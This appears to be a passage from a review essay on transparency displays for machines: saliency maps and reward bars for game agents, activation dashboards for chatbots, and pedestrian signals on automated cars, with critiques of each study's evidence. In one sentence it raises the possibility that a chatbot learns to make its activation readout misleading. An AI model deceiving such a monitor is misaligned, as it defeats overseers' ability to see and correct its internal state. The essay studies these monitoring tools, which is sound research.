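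In the second task, ten new clips stopped just before Pacman made an important move. One group saw the last three frames as screenshots and the other saw them as saliency maps. The group with maps predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the group with screenshots 56.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the published ranges are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 9 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The maps also left out the walls and made objects hard to identify, so this group lacked some useful information.

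The maps seemed to help most when the agent did something a human player would not expect. In one clip, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. With screenshots, 75% of participants expected Pacman to go for the cherry. With maps, which marked the pellets as important, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down.

The maps did better in one other clip and the screenshots in a third. None of these three differences would be significant after correction for ten comparisons, but a separate test supports the finding that the effect of the maps varied between clips. This is plausible, since a display can add little when people can already guess the move, as when a car has nearly stopped.

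### Rewards with names

Instead of looking for something nameable in a finished network, designers can train it to produce outputs that already have names. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this with a game in which an agent repeatedly had to attack one of four objects. The agent learned a separate value for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a city. Its value for an attack was the sum of these:

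$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The display drew each part as a bar. For example, one attack might have bars of +100 for destroying an enemy fort and −40 for damaging a friendly one, while another had +50 and −5. An observer could see that the agent would choose the first attack, because its total was higher (60 against 45), and that the agent predicted this attack would do more damage to its own side than the second would.

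The 124 participants had no training in AI and saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation. Because the explanation came after the prediction, it could only help participants predict later decisions.

| Decision | Predictions |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | at least 75% correct even without an explanation |
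| 4 | 77% wrong overall, and most of those who were right had seen reward bars |
| 6, 9 and 11 | best with no explanation, worst with both |
| 10 and 12 | no better than random guessing (25%) in any group |

Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session. They argue against combining the decisions because the positive and negative effects would cancel out, but if so, the displays did not make people better at predicting this agent overall. The differences at single decisions are also uncertain, because with about 31 people per group, a gap of up to roughly 25 points could be due to chance.

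Too much information probably explains some of the failures. At decision 6, people without an explanation could correctly assume that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who had seen both displays tried to weigh everything on the screen. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had at least eight minutes per decision.

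### Describing an agent without predicting it

At the end of the session, the group with both displays described how the agent worked significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Combining the groups to isolate each display showed a significant effect of the reward bars (p = 0.012) and weaker evidence for an effect of the saliency maps (p = 0.086).

Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, discovered a flaw in the agent. Many of its values still included a large penalty for attacking friendly objects, even though after training it did so only when it had no other option. It had learned these values while still making some random moves, including attacks on its own side. The flaw would have been hard to spot from the agent's behaviour without the bars, but most of the roughly 60 people who saw them did not mention it.

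Some of the improvement in the descriptions may come from the labels. Someone who has watched bars for six types of reward can guess that the agent tries to maximise its score, just as visitors could learn R5's purpose from the words "Detect Human". Predicting the agent's move also requires knowing how those rewards add up in a new situation.

In 2021, Huber, Weitz and colleagues published a larger test of saliency maps, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, which did not ask people to predict moves. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One received the normal score, one received points only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent, picked the objects they thought most important to its play, described its strategy and decided which of two agents they would rather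 have play for them.

Adding saliency maps made no significant difference. Participants did better when the software picked clips of varied moments at which the agent's possible moves differed greatly in value, rather than clips of random moments. Choosing good examples of an agent's behaviour may therefore help people understand it more than adding a map to every frame.

Most participants didn't mention the maps when they explained their answers. Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps were hard to follow in a moving video and that people didn't know what to conclude from them. One participant wondered whether an agent that "looked" around the board was better or worse than one that focused on a small area. Anderson and colleagues had also compared the maps to looking, introducing theirs as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This comparison is misleading because the network receives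 the whole screen at once. A bright object on such a map means that changing the object would change the output.

A saliency map seems most useful when the agent depends on something it should ignore. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a survey in which 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels", extra marks on the screen. After watching it without a map, 68% of the students thought it was mainly following the ball. After watching it with the map, 68% said it was using the hint pixels. All the students saw the videos without maps first, so a second viewing may have helped, but they probably would not have noticed the hint pixels without the map.

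Later work has not settled whether these displays help people predict an agent's moves. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined reward bars with selected clips and tested in two studies whether people could identify an agent's preferences. The clips added little, possibly because an agent's preferences are largely the relative importance of its rewards, which the bars show directly.

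*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists object saliency maps and reward decomposition as available methods. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have used saliency maps mainly for exploration, and only two earlier studies analysed them systematically and quantitatively. One found that the parts of the screen that mattered to agents playing Atari games gradually became more similar to the parts human players look at, and that this was associated with better play. Such measurements can help researchers monitor training, but they don't test whether a person can read the maps.

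### Gauges for a chatbot

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argue in *The System Model and the User Model* that a chatbot, although it already communicates in words, also needs a separate display, just as a car needs a fuel gauge. They propose a dashboard next to the conversation that shows two of the network's internal representations in real time. The "User Model" represents the person it is talking to, such as their age or gender, and the "System Model" represents the network itself, such as whether it is currently writing fiction or giving factual information.

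Their example of a User Model comes from Portuguese, in which speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. In English, the same assumption could affect the advice without appearing in the text.

The proposed dashboard depends on networks containing representations that people can interpret. Viégas and Wattenberg cite a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which nevertheless represented the state of the board internally. They acknowledge the opposing view that language models are a haphazard collection of statistics. But a dashboard needs only a few interpretable representations, even if most of the network remains opaque.

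A chatbot's answers about itself can be convincing but wrong. A readout of its activations is harder to get than an answer, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about itself. However, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a system might learn to make the readout misleading too.

They recommend plain dials and lights instead of cartoon characters, because a drawn face or figure would imply far more than the data justify. The designers of Ada had the same concern but chose unfamiliar patterns that visitors had to learn to read, whereas a labelled gauge needs little learning. The dashboard could also highlight sudden changes, such as a switch from fact to fiction. Even accurate information can be unwelcome. For example, a programmer might not want to see a coding assistant's estimate of their skill.

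Tesla's touchscreen does something similar by showing people in the car the vehicles, lanes and pedestrians that the software has recognised. At traffic lights, nearby cars sometimes jump between lanes on the screen. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this a useful reminder that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. That is plausible, but a passenger could also think the screen is faulty and trust the driving as much as before. Engineers defined the categories that Tesla's software uses, so the display doesn't have to find them first, as a display for a language model would.

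Viégas and Wattenberg call their argument untested. They had not run a user study or found specific evidence of either model in a large system.

### What TalkTuner's users saw

A year later, they and their colleagues built TalkTuner, a working dashboard for the User Model, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Next to the conversation, it shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users can also fix an attribute at a chosen value and have the chatbot answer again.

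The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. To get a reading during a real conversation, the software adds a hidden sentence that begins "I think the age of this user is" and applies the probe to the activations at its end.

A possible weakness of this method is that the sentence might prompt the network to work out an age that it was not otherwise using. Chen and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, the control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They did so because earlier research had found that the best direction for reading a feature is not always the best one for changing a model's behaviour. Both sets identified the attributes of the artificial users well, which is some evidence that the information is available without the extra sentence.

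They also tested whether the directions affect the chatbot's answers. They shifted the activations towards opposite values, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and asked another language model, GPT-4, to match each answer to its value. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display probes: attribute identified | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
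| Control probes: attribute identified | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Display probes: answers matched correctly | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: answers matched correctly | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The chatbot's answers depend on these directions. For example, it stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii when the researchers set socioeconomic status to low. But the dashboard reads from one set of probes and makes changes with the other, so users are not adjusting exactly what the display shows.

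Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme, once without the dashboard, once with its display and once with its controls as well. Most had a background in science or technology. After six rounds of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time, clearly worse than with the artificial users. Averaged over all rounds, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

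A state display should show what the network is representing, even when that representation is wrong, so it shouldn't be judged by its accuracy about the user. One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses. The display was probably showing the chatbot's mistaken representation of him correctly, and it helped him understand the odd advice. Chen and colleagues observed several cases like this.

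The controls let participants run small experiments. One participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set socioeconomic status to low and received an eight-day plan. Nearly half of the participants found some kind of biased answer. On average, participants rated their desire to see the User Model at 6.1 out of 7.

Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the dashboard described them correctly, and often trusted it less after finding stereotyped answers. This is only partly calibrated reliance, because an accurate profile is a poor reason to believe a chatbot's answers. A chatbot can correctly infer someone's age and still give them bad advice.

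The study didn't ask participants to predict what the chatbot would do. The researchers could have paused after each question, asked participants whether the chatbot would recommend a dress or a suit, and compared the predictions of people who had the dashboard with those of people who had only the conversation. This would have shown whether people could use the display to anticipate the answer.

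### Forecasting a chatbot's personality

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 people online and asked them for forecasts. The participants designed a chatbot for emotional support by writing a system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a conversation begins. The display predicted the chatbot's personality from the model's activations at the end of this prompt.

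The display covered eight pairs of traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic, funny and serious, and sycophantic and honest. For each pair, the researchers had the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write replies under opposite instructions, then subtracted the average activations for one set of replies from those for the other, as in the example above. The display showed the scores as a ring of wedges that extended further out for stronger traits, with desirable traits on a green side and harmful ones on a red side. It changed when users rewrote the prompt but, unlike TalkTuner's dashboard, not during the conversation.

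All participants forecast the eight traits on a scale from 0 to 10 before seeing any display. About half then saw the ring, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could talk to their chatbot for ten minutes and revise its prompt. Karny and colleagues compared the forecasts with the display's scores and found significant errors for 11 of the 15 traits they could analyse. The forecasts were higher than the scores for empathy, honesty and humour, and lower for seriousness and sycophancy.

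The study can't show whether the display improved people's forecasts, because nobody made a second forecast after seeing it. It also can't show how well people predicted the chatbot's behaviour, because it didn't compare their forecasts with what the chatbot went on to write. If the display was wrong about a chatbot and the user was right, the study counted the user's forecast as wrong.

Some of the 11 errors may come from the scale. The scores have no constant $b$, and the software labels every positive score with one trait and every negative score with its opposite. If zero is too far towards "funny", chatbots that are neither funny nor serious will appear serious, and users will seem to overestimate the first trait and underestimate the second. The results show this pattern for funny and serious, casual and formal, and honest and sycophantic. The two errors in each pair also came from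 a single forecast, so they are not independent.

Users also didn't know what a full score meant. Karny and colleagues set the ends of each scale with prompts written to express a trait as strongly as possible, and found that shorter prompts gave more extreme scores for the same content. A user who predicted an empathy score of 8 out of 10 may have had something much less extreme in mind. Stretching a scale or moving its zero point has much less effect on whether users who expected more of a trait also received higher scores. Users did fairly well by this measure, as their predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy).

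The evidence that the display is accurate is indirect. Karny and colleagues had another language model write prompts to request each trait at five levels, then checked whether the scores rose with the level. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight pairs, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. This shows that the scores reflect the traits requested in a prompt, which may differ from what the chatbot does. In one case, the display seemed to predict such a difference. A participant had explicitly asked for honesty, the display showed that the chatbot would not prioritise it, and the chatbot later gave false information.

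The display did not change how people designed their chatbots or how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour:

| After the conversation | Without the display | With the display | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | no |
| Reached the desired personality (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | no |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | yes (p = 0.042) |

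Karny and colleagues conclude that the display increased trust, but the evidence is weak. The group with the display gave a significantly higher final trust rating, but this was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. That group had also reported slightly, though not significantly, more trust before seeing the display, and the increase in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).

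People who saw the display nevertheless rated it very helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to use it again (6.05). They had little way of knowing which parts to trust. The wedges for hallucination and empathy looked equally definite, and pointing at either showed an exact percentage with no indication of how reliable it was.

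## Experiments in which the display is wrong or misread

On the chatbot display, an unreliable score looked exactly like a reliable one. Pedestrians also can't tell whether a car's lights are correct when they indicate that it will stop, but they find out within seconds. Researchers have used simulators to study what people do when the lights are wrong.

### Four ways a display can mislead

The machine's estimate of its own state can be wrong. Suppose a worn sensor in the corridor robot reads 60% charge when the battery is almost empty. The display shows 60%, and soon afterwards the robot stops in front of a lift. A more faithful display would not help, because this one already shows the value the robot's software uses.

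An encoding can hide the state that matters, as when a robot pulses almost the same red for a fault and for a blocked path. A car's signal that it is giving way can also mislead on a road with several lanes, because it applies only to that car. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this with 45 people on a virtual four-lane street. Some cars showed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), some showed what the pedestrian should do ("Walk" or "Stop"), and some showed nothing. People made mistakes mainly when a car in another lane gave way and signalled it. They misjudged the situation more often when the signals were instructions, plausibly because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road, while "Braking" describes one car. Earlier experiments had found "WALK" clearer than more ambiguous wording, so the message that newcomers understand best may also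 be the riskiest when there are several cars.

An observer can also attribute the image to the wrong cause, as Ada's visitors may have done when they took the room's silence to mean that it could not hear them. In *Uncertainty on Display*, a virtual-reality study by Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), a car showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" with its confidence as a percentage. Nobody had explained the number, and four of the 26 participants thought it was the battery level. Observers make such mistakes about cars without a display too. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), pedestrians often thought that a car slowing down to let them pass had broken down.

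Finally, engineers can update the machine after people have learned its display. In the earlier example, a probe gave a chatbot's average warm reply a score of 2.5 and its average cold reply −2.5. If retraining moved the average activations to (6, 0) for warm replies and (1, 6) for cold ones, the old probe would score them −0.9 and 0.9, and the display would label warm replies cold. Engineers could fix this by training a new probe. But if an update changes what the corridor robot does after "searching", the nurse's prediction will be wrong even if the display is correct. No experiment described here changed a machine after people had learned its display.

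### Cars that signal a stop and drive on

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people meet a car twelve times in virtual reality. The researchers told them beforehand that a green person on the front of the car meant it would stop and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. The display was always right for nine people and wrong once for the other nine, in the ninth encounter, when the car either showed the green person and drove on or showed the yellow hand and stopped.

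All nine waited, but this is only weak evidence that people would not step in front of the car, because the researchers alternated the two errors and only four or five people saw the dangerous one. Even if a third of all people would step out in that situation, a group that small would include none of them 13% to 20% of the time. The others also waited, although their car stopped while showing the yellow hand and they could have crossed safely. All nine decisions fit a rule of crossing only when the display and the car's movement agree.

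Seven of the nine hesitated during the false signal, and their average ratings of safety, trust and confidence fell sharply but recovered in the next encounter. The published percentages imply only one or two hesitations in the 27 encounters that followed. Holländer and colleagues write in their abstract that malfunctions motivate people to ignore the display, but their results contradict this, since everyone did what the display indicated in every later encounter.

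Their statistical tests also give weak support to the claim that one malfunction strongly affects perceived safety and confidence. The tests compare all the ratings from the two groups, and the group that saw the error gave *higher* ratings over the whole session (4.31 against 3.88 for safety, and 4.01 against 3.56 for confidence). Their graph shows a drop in the ninth encounter, but they report no separate test of it.

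Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, ran a larger experiment in a walk-in simulator. A car came round a blind corner at 30 miles per hour towards a single-lane road. The consent form told participants that a pulsing white light band meant the car would stop. Without the light, the car sometimes stopped and sometimes didn't. For one group, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other a second after.

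Each person had seen 18 correct signals, plus one in practice, when the light came on and the car drove on at full speed. It was 38 metres away, so it reached them in a little under three seconds, about as long as it takes to walk across the lane. Twelve encounters later, six of them with a correct signal, the car gave a second false signal. These are the numbers of people in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* who were on the road as the car passed:

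| Car that did not stop | Early-light group | Late-light group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light, before the first false signal | 3 of 336 encounters | 1 of 300 encounters | 0.6% |
| First false signal | 10 of 28 people | 9 of 25 people | 36% |
| Second false signal | 0 of 28 people | 5 of 25 people | 9% |

The figures leave out seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not stopping. They also don't count the people who stepped out and retreated in time, so more than 36% reacted to the first false signal.

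The experiment doesn't directly show how many people felt safe when they stepped out. Participants rated the risk at about 8 out of 10 when the signal was false, but only after the car had passed. Many of them set off as soon as the light came on, which is better evidence of how they felt at that moment.

It is also unclear how much the 18 correct signals contributed. People entered the road sooner as the trials went on, which suggests that they came to rely more on the light, but they had also read at the start that it meant the car was yielding. To separate the effect of experience from that of the written explanation, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the false signal after only one or two correct ones.

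Trust ratings recovered immediately after the first false signal, though not completely in the early-light group. Despite this recovery, both groups waited longer than before to enter the road, and the share caught by a false signal fell from 36% to 9%. Some of this caution may be specific to experiments, where people who have been tricked once expect it to happen again.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more accidents, but only people used to the late light were on the road at the second false signal. They suggest that the early light had left people enough time to check whether the car was slowing. Another possible explanation is the timing of the test. Given the car's speed and braking, the late-light group was used to seeing the light come on at about 21 or 31 metres, so a light at 38 metres may have looked like a chance to cross with room to spare.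 However, that should have affected how people responded to the first false signal too, when the groups did equally badly.

The simulator may exaggerate how much people rely on displays, because the researchers had made the light brighter after people overlooked it in pilot tests. UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, describes two field studies that used a car with a display and a disguised driver at crossings without traffic lights. The display did not change how long pedestrians took to decide, and the car's movement remained an important cue. A false signal is less likely to hurt people who barely use the display, though they also gain little from it.

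### When 95% accuracy makes things worse

People can calibrate their reliance on a display only if another source of information lets them notice when the display is wrong. For a pedestrian, that source is mainly the car's movement, and the benefit of the display depends on whether the pedestrian keeps watching that movement.

Consider only cars that are not going to stop. Let $f$ be the share of them that falsely signal a stop, $m$ the share that a person watching the car's movement would misjudge, and $r$ the share of people who follow the display without watching the car. If everybody waits when there is no signal, and the errors of display and watcher are independent, the share of these cars that somebody steps in front of is

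$$h = f\,[\,r + (1-r)\,m\,]$$

Without a display it is simply $m$. Suppose the display is right 95% of the time ($f = 0.05$) and people who watch the car are right 98% of the time ($m = 0.02$):

| Situation | People who step out, per 1,000 cars that do not stop |
|---|---|
| No display | 20 |
| Display, everyone still watches the car | 1 |
| Display, 20% stop watching | 11 |
| Display, 39% stop watching | 20 |
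| Display, 60% stop watching | 30 |
| Display, nobody watches | 50 |

The same display can almost eliminate dangerous mistakes or more than double them. In this model, it can increase harm only if it is wrong more often than people who judge by watching the car. But a display that is 99.9% reliable on average can be much less reliable in fog. Fog also makes the car harder to see, so the display and the watcher are more likely to fail together than the formula assumes.

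When cars had no light, people in the simulator were on the road in front of only 0.6% of those that did not stop. If $m$ is that low, a display that is right 95% of the time becomes harmful once about 12% of people stop watching. The first false signal misled three times that share, and the second misled slightly less. These figures come from one simulator, so they illustrate the danger but do not measure it on real roads.

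Trust can also rise quickly when nothing goes wrong. Kundinger, Wintersberger and Riener's *(Over)Trust in Automated Driving* reports that a 45-minute ride in a partly automated car on a test track significantly increased trust among 30 participants. A more reliable display gives fewer false signals, but people are probably less prepared for each one.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A pedestrian soon discovers that a signal was false, but someone looking at a misleading saliency map may never find out, because there is usually no correct map to compare it with. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed two tests that don't require a correct map.

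The first test replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change. For the simple model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a map of the gradient (how strongly each input affects the output) shows $w_1$ and $w_2$, so new weights give a new map. The second test shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

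| Type of map | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changed | changed substantially |
| GradCAM, which marks larger regions | changed | changed, more fragmented |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each layer | did not change | changed, but still marked most of the object |
| Gradient multiplied by input | plus and minus signs scrambled, outline still visible | signs changed, outline still visible |

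In the last row, each pixel's score is its brightness times its gradient, so a black background always scores zero. The map of a handwritten digit therefore shows the digit's shape even if the network hasn't learned to recognize digits. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A neat outline of a bird is therefore not a good reason to find a map convincing, since it only shows where the bird is, which is obvious from the photograph.

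Later work weakened the verdict on guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the random-weights test depends on the pictures used. If a picture contains only one object, a random network's map may well mark that object too. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. Both marked the object that determined the answer, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

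Researchers have kept using the tests despite this criticism. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) includes them in its review of evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to a newer type of image classifier. The tests are best treated as a minimum requirement, because a map that passes depends on the network in some way, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

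### Stories about game-playing agents

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain how agents play Atari games. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the map lit up around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the gap should stay bright wherever it is. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the gap's brightness varied with its position, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.

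The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man:

| What the map suggested | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | the agent played worse to varying degrees, but the map hardly changed |
| the agent watches for enemies close to it | moved enemies closer or further away | almost no effect on how bright they were |

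Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts such as "gap" and the agent's behaviour. The maps may still have been faithful. The Breakout agent may have depended on a gap in one particular place, and the map may have shown this correctly. The observer's mistake would then be to infer that the agent aimed at gaps in general. The Amidar map usefully drew attention to the score, which the agent did depend on, though few people would have guessed it. But the map didn't show what the agent used the score for.

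The tests covered only one type of agent and two games, but the advice to use such maps only for exploration still fits how most researchers use them.

### Showing uncertainty

A display that shows how uncertain the machine is should let people know when to check for themselves. The best evidence for this is the first IMPACT experiment, in which uncertainty information helped operators reject wrong plans. However, those operators had far more time to decide than a pedestrian has.

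Luo and colleagues tested how pedestrians responded to a car that communicated a confidence of 90% or 20%, either as text or through its motion. In the motion version, the car braked, sped up slightly and braked again, more abruptly when its confidence was low. People found the text clearer, and they felt safer when the car's confidence was high. One said they would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, but others said they would wait for 100%, which a real car might never show.

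The car always stopped, so the study can't show whether the percentage would protect anyone from a car that doesn't. The study also had no condition without a confidence signal. The comparison between text and movement is not quite fair because the cars with text braked smoothly, which may explain why people thought a car showing 20% was more certain than one that braked unevenly. Luo and colleagues mention a study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, in which showing confidence made the robot seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures.

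### Showing faults

Another remedy is for the machine to show when something has gone wrong. In *Calibrating Pedestrians' Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Faas, Kraus and colleagues (2021) asked whether displaying a car's intent helps pedestrians calibrate their trust and cross safely. Luo and colleagues describe a design by Faas's group with two signals, one for automated driving and one for the intention to yield. If the yielding signal doesn't appear, pedestrians are supposed to recognise a malfunction or misjudgement.

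This might alert people to a missing signal, although a car that doesn't intend to stop looks the same. It would not have helped in the simulator, where the light was on when it should have been off. A separate fault light could help there, but only if the car's software detected the error.

According to *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition*, Kraus and colleagues found in a driving simulator that trust fell after a malfunction when the system gave little information about itself, but not when it was highly transparent. Whether that steady trust was well calibrated depends on the fault. Keeping one's trust is reasonable if the information shows that the fault was harmless or limited to unusual conditions, but losing some would be better if the fault could return at any time.

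Experiencing a false signal seems to have made people much more careful in the simulator, so a safe demonstration of one might work better than a warning. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians about the display's limits, including that a car may be signalling to somebody else, but they did not test such a lesson.

### Connecting the display to what controls the action

A designer can rule out some false signals by controlling the display with the same variables that control the machine. If a car's light comes on only when the brakes are slowing the car, it can't stay lit while the car drives on at full speed. But the light then comes on later, and people in the late-light group entered the road later than those in the early-light group. Such a light also can't show whether the car will stop completely, or whom it is stopping for.

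Delaying the light is not enough. The late-light group had seen it come on only after braking began, yet just as many of them were on the road at the first false signal. They had apparently learned to trust the light without checking that the car was slowing. The experiment did not test a light that physically could not come on without braking, so the case for this remedy rests on how it works rather than on a test with people.

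It is harder to apply to a neural network, because engineers first have to find the variables that affect the output. TalkTuner's dashboard, for example, could show the readings of its control probes, which would be slightly less accurate but more closely connected to the chatbot's answers. Engineers would still have to retest that connection whenever they retrained the network.
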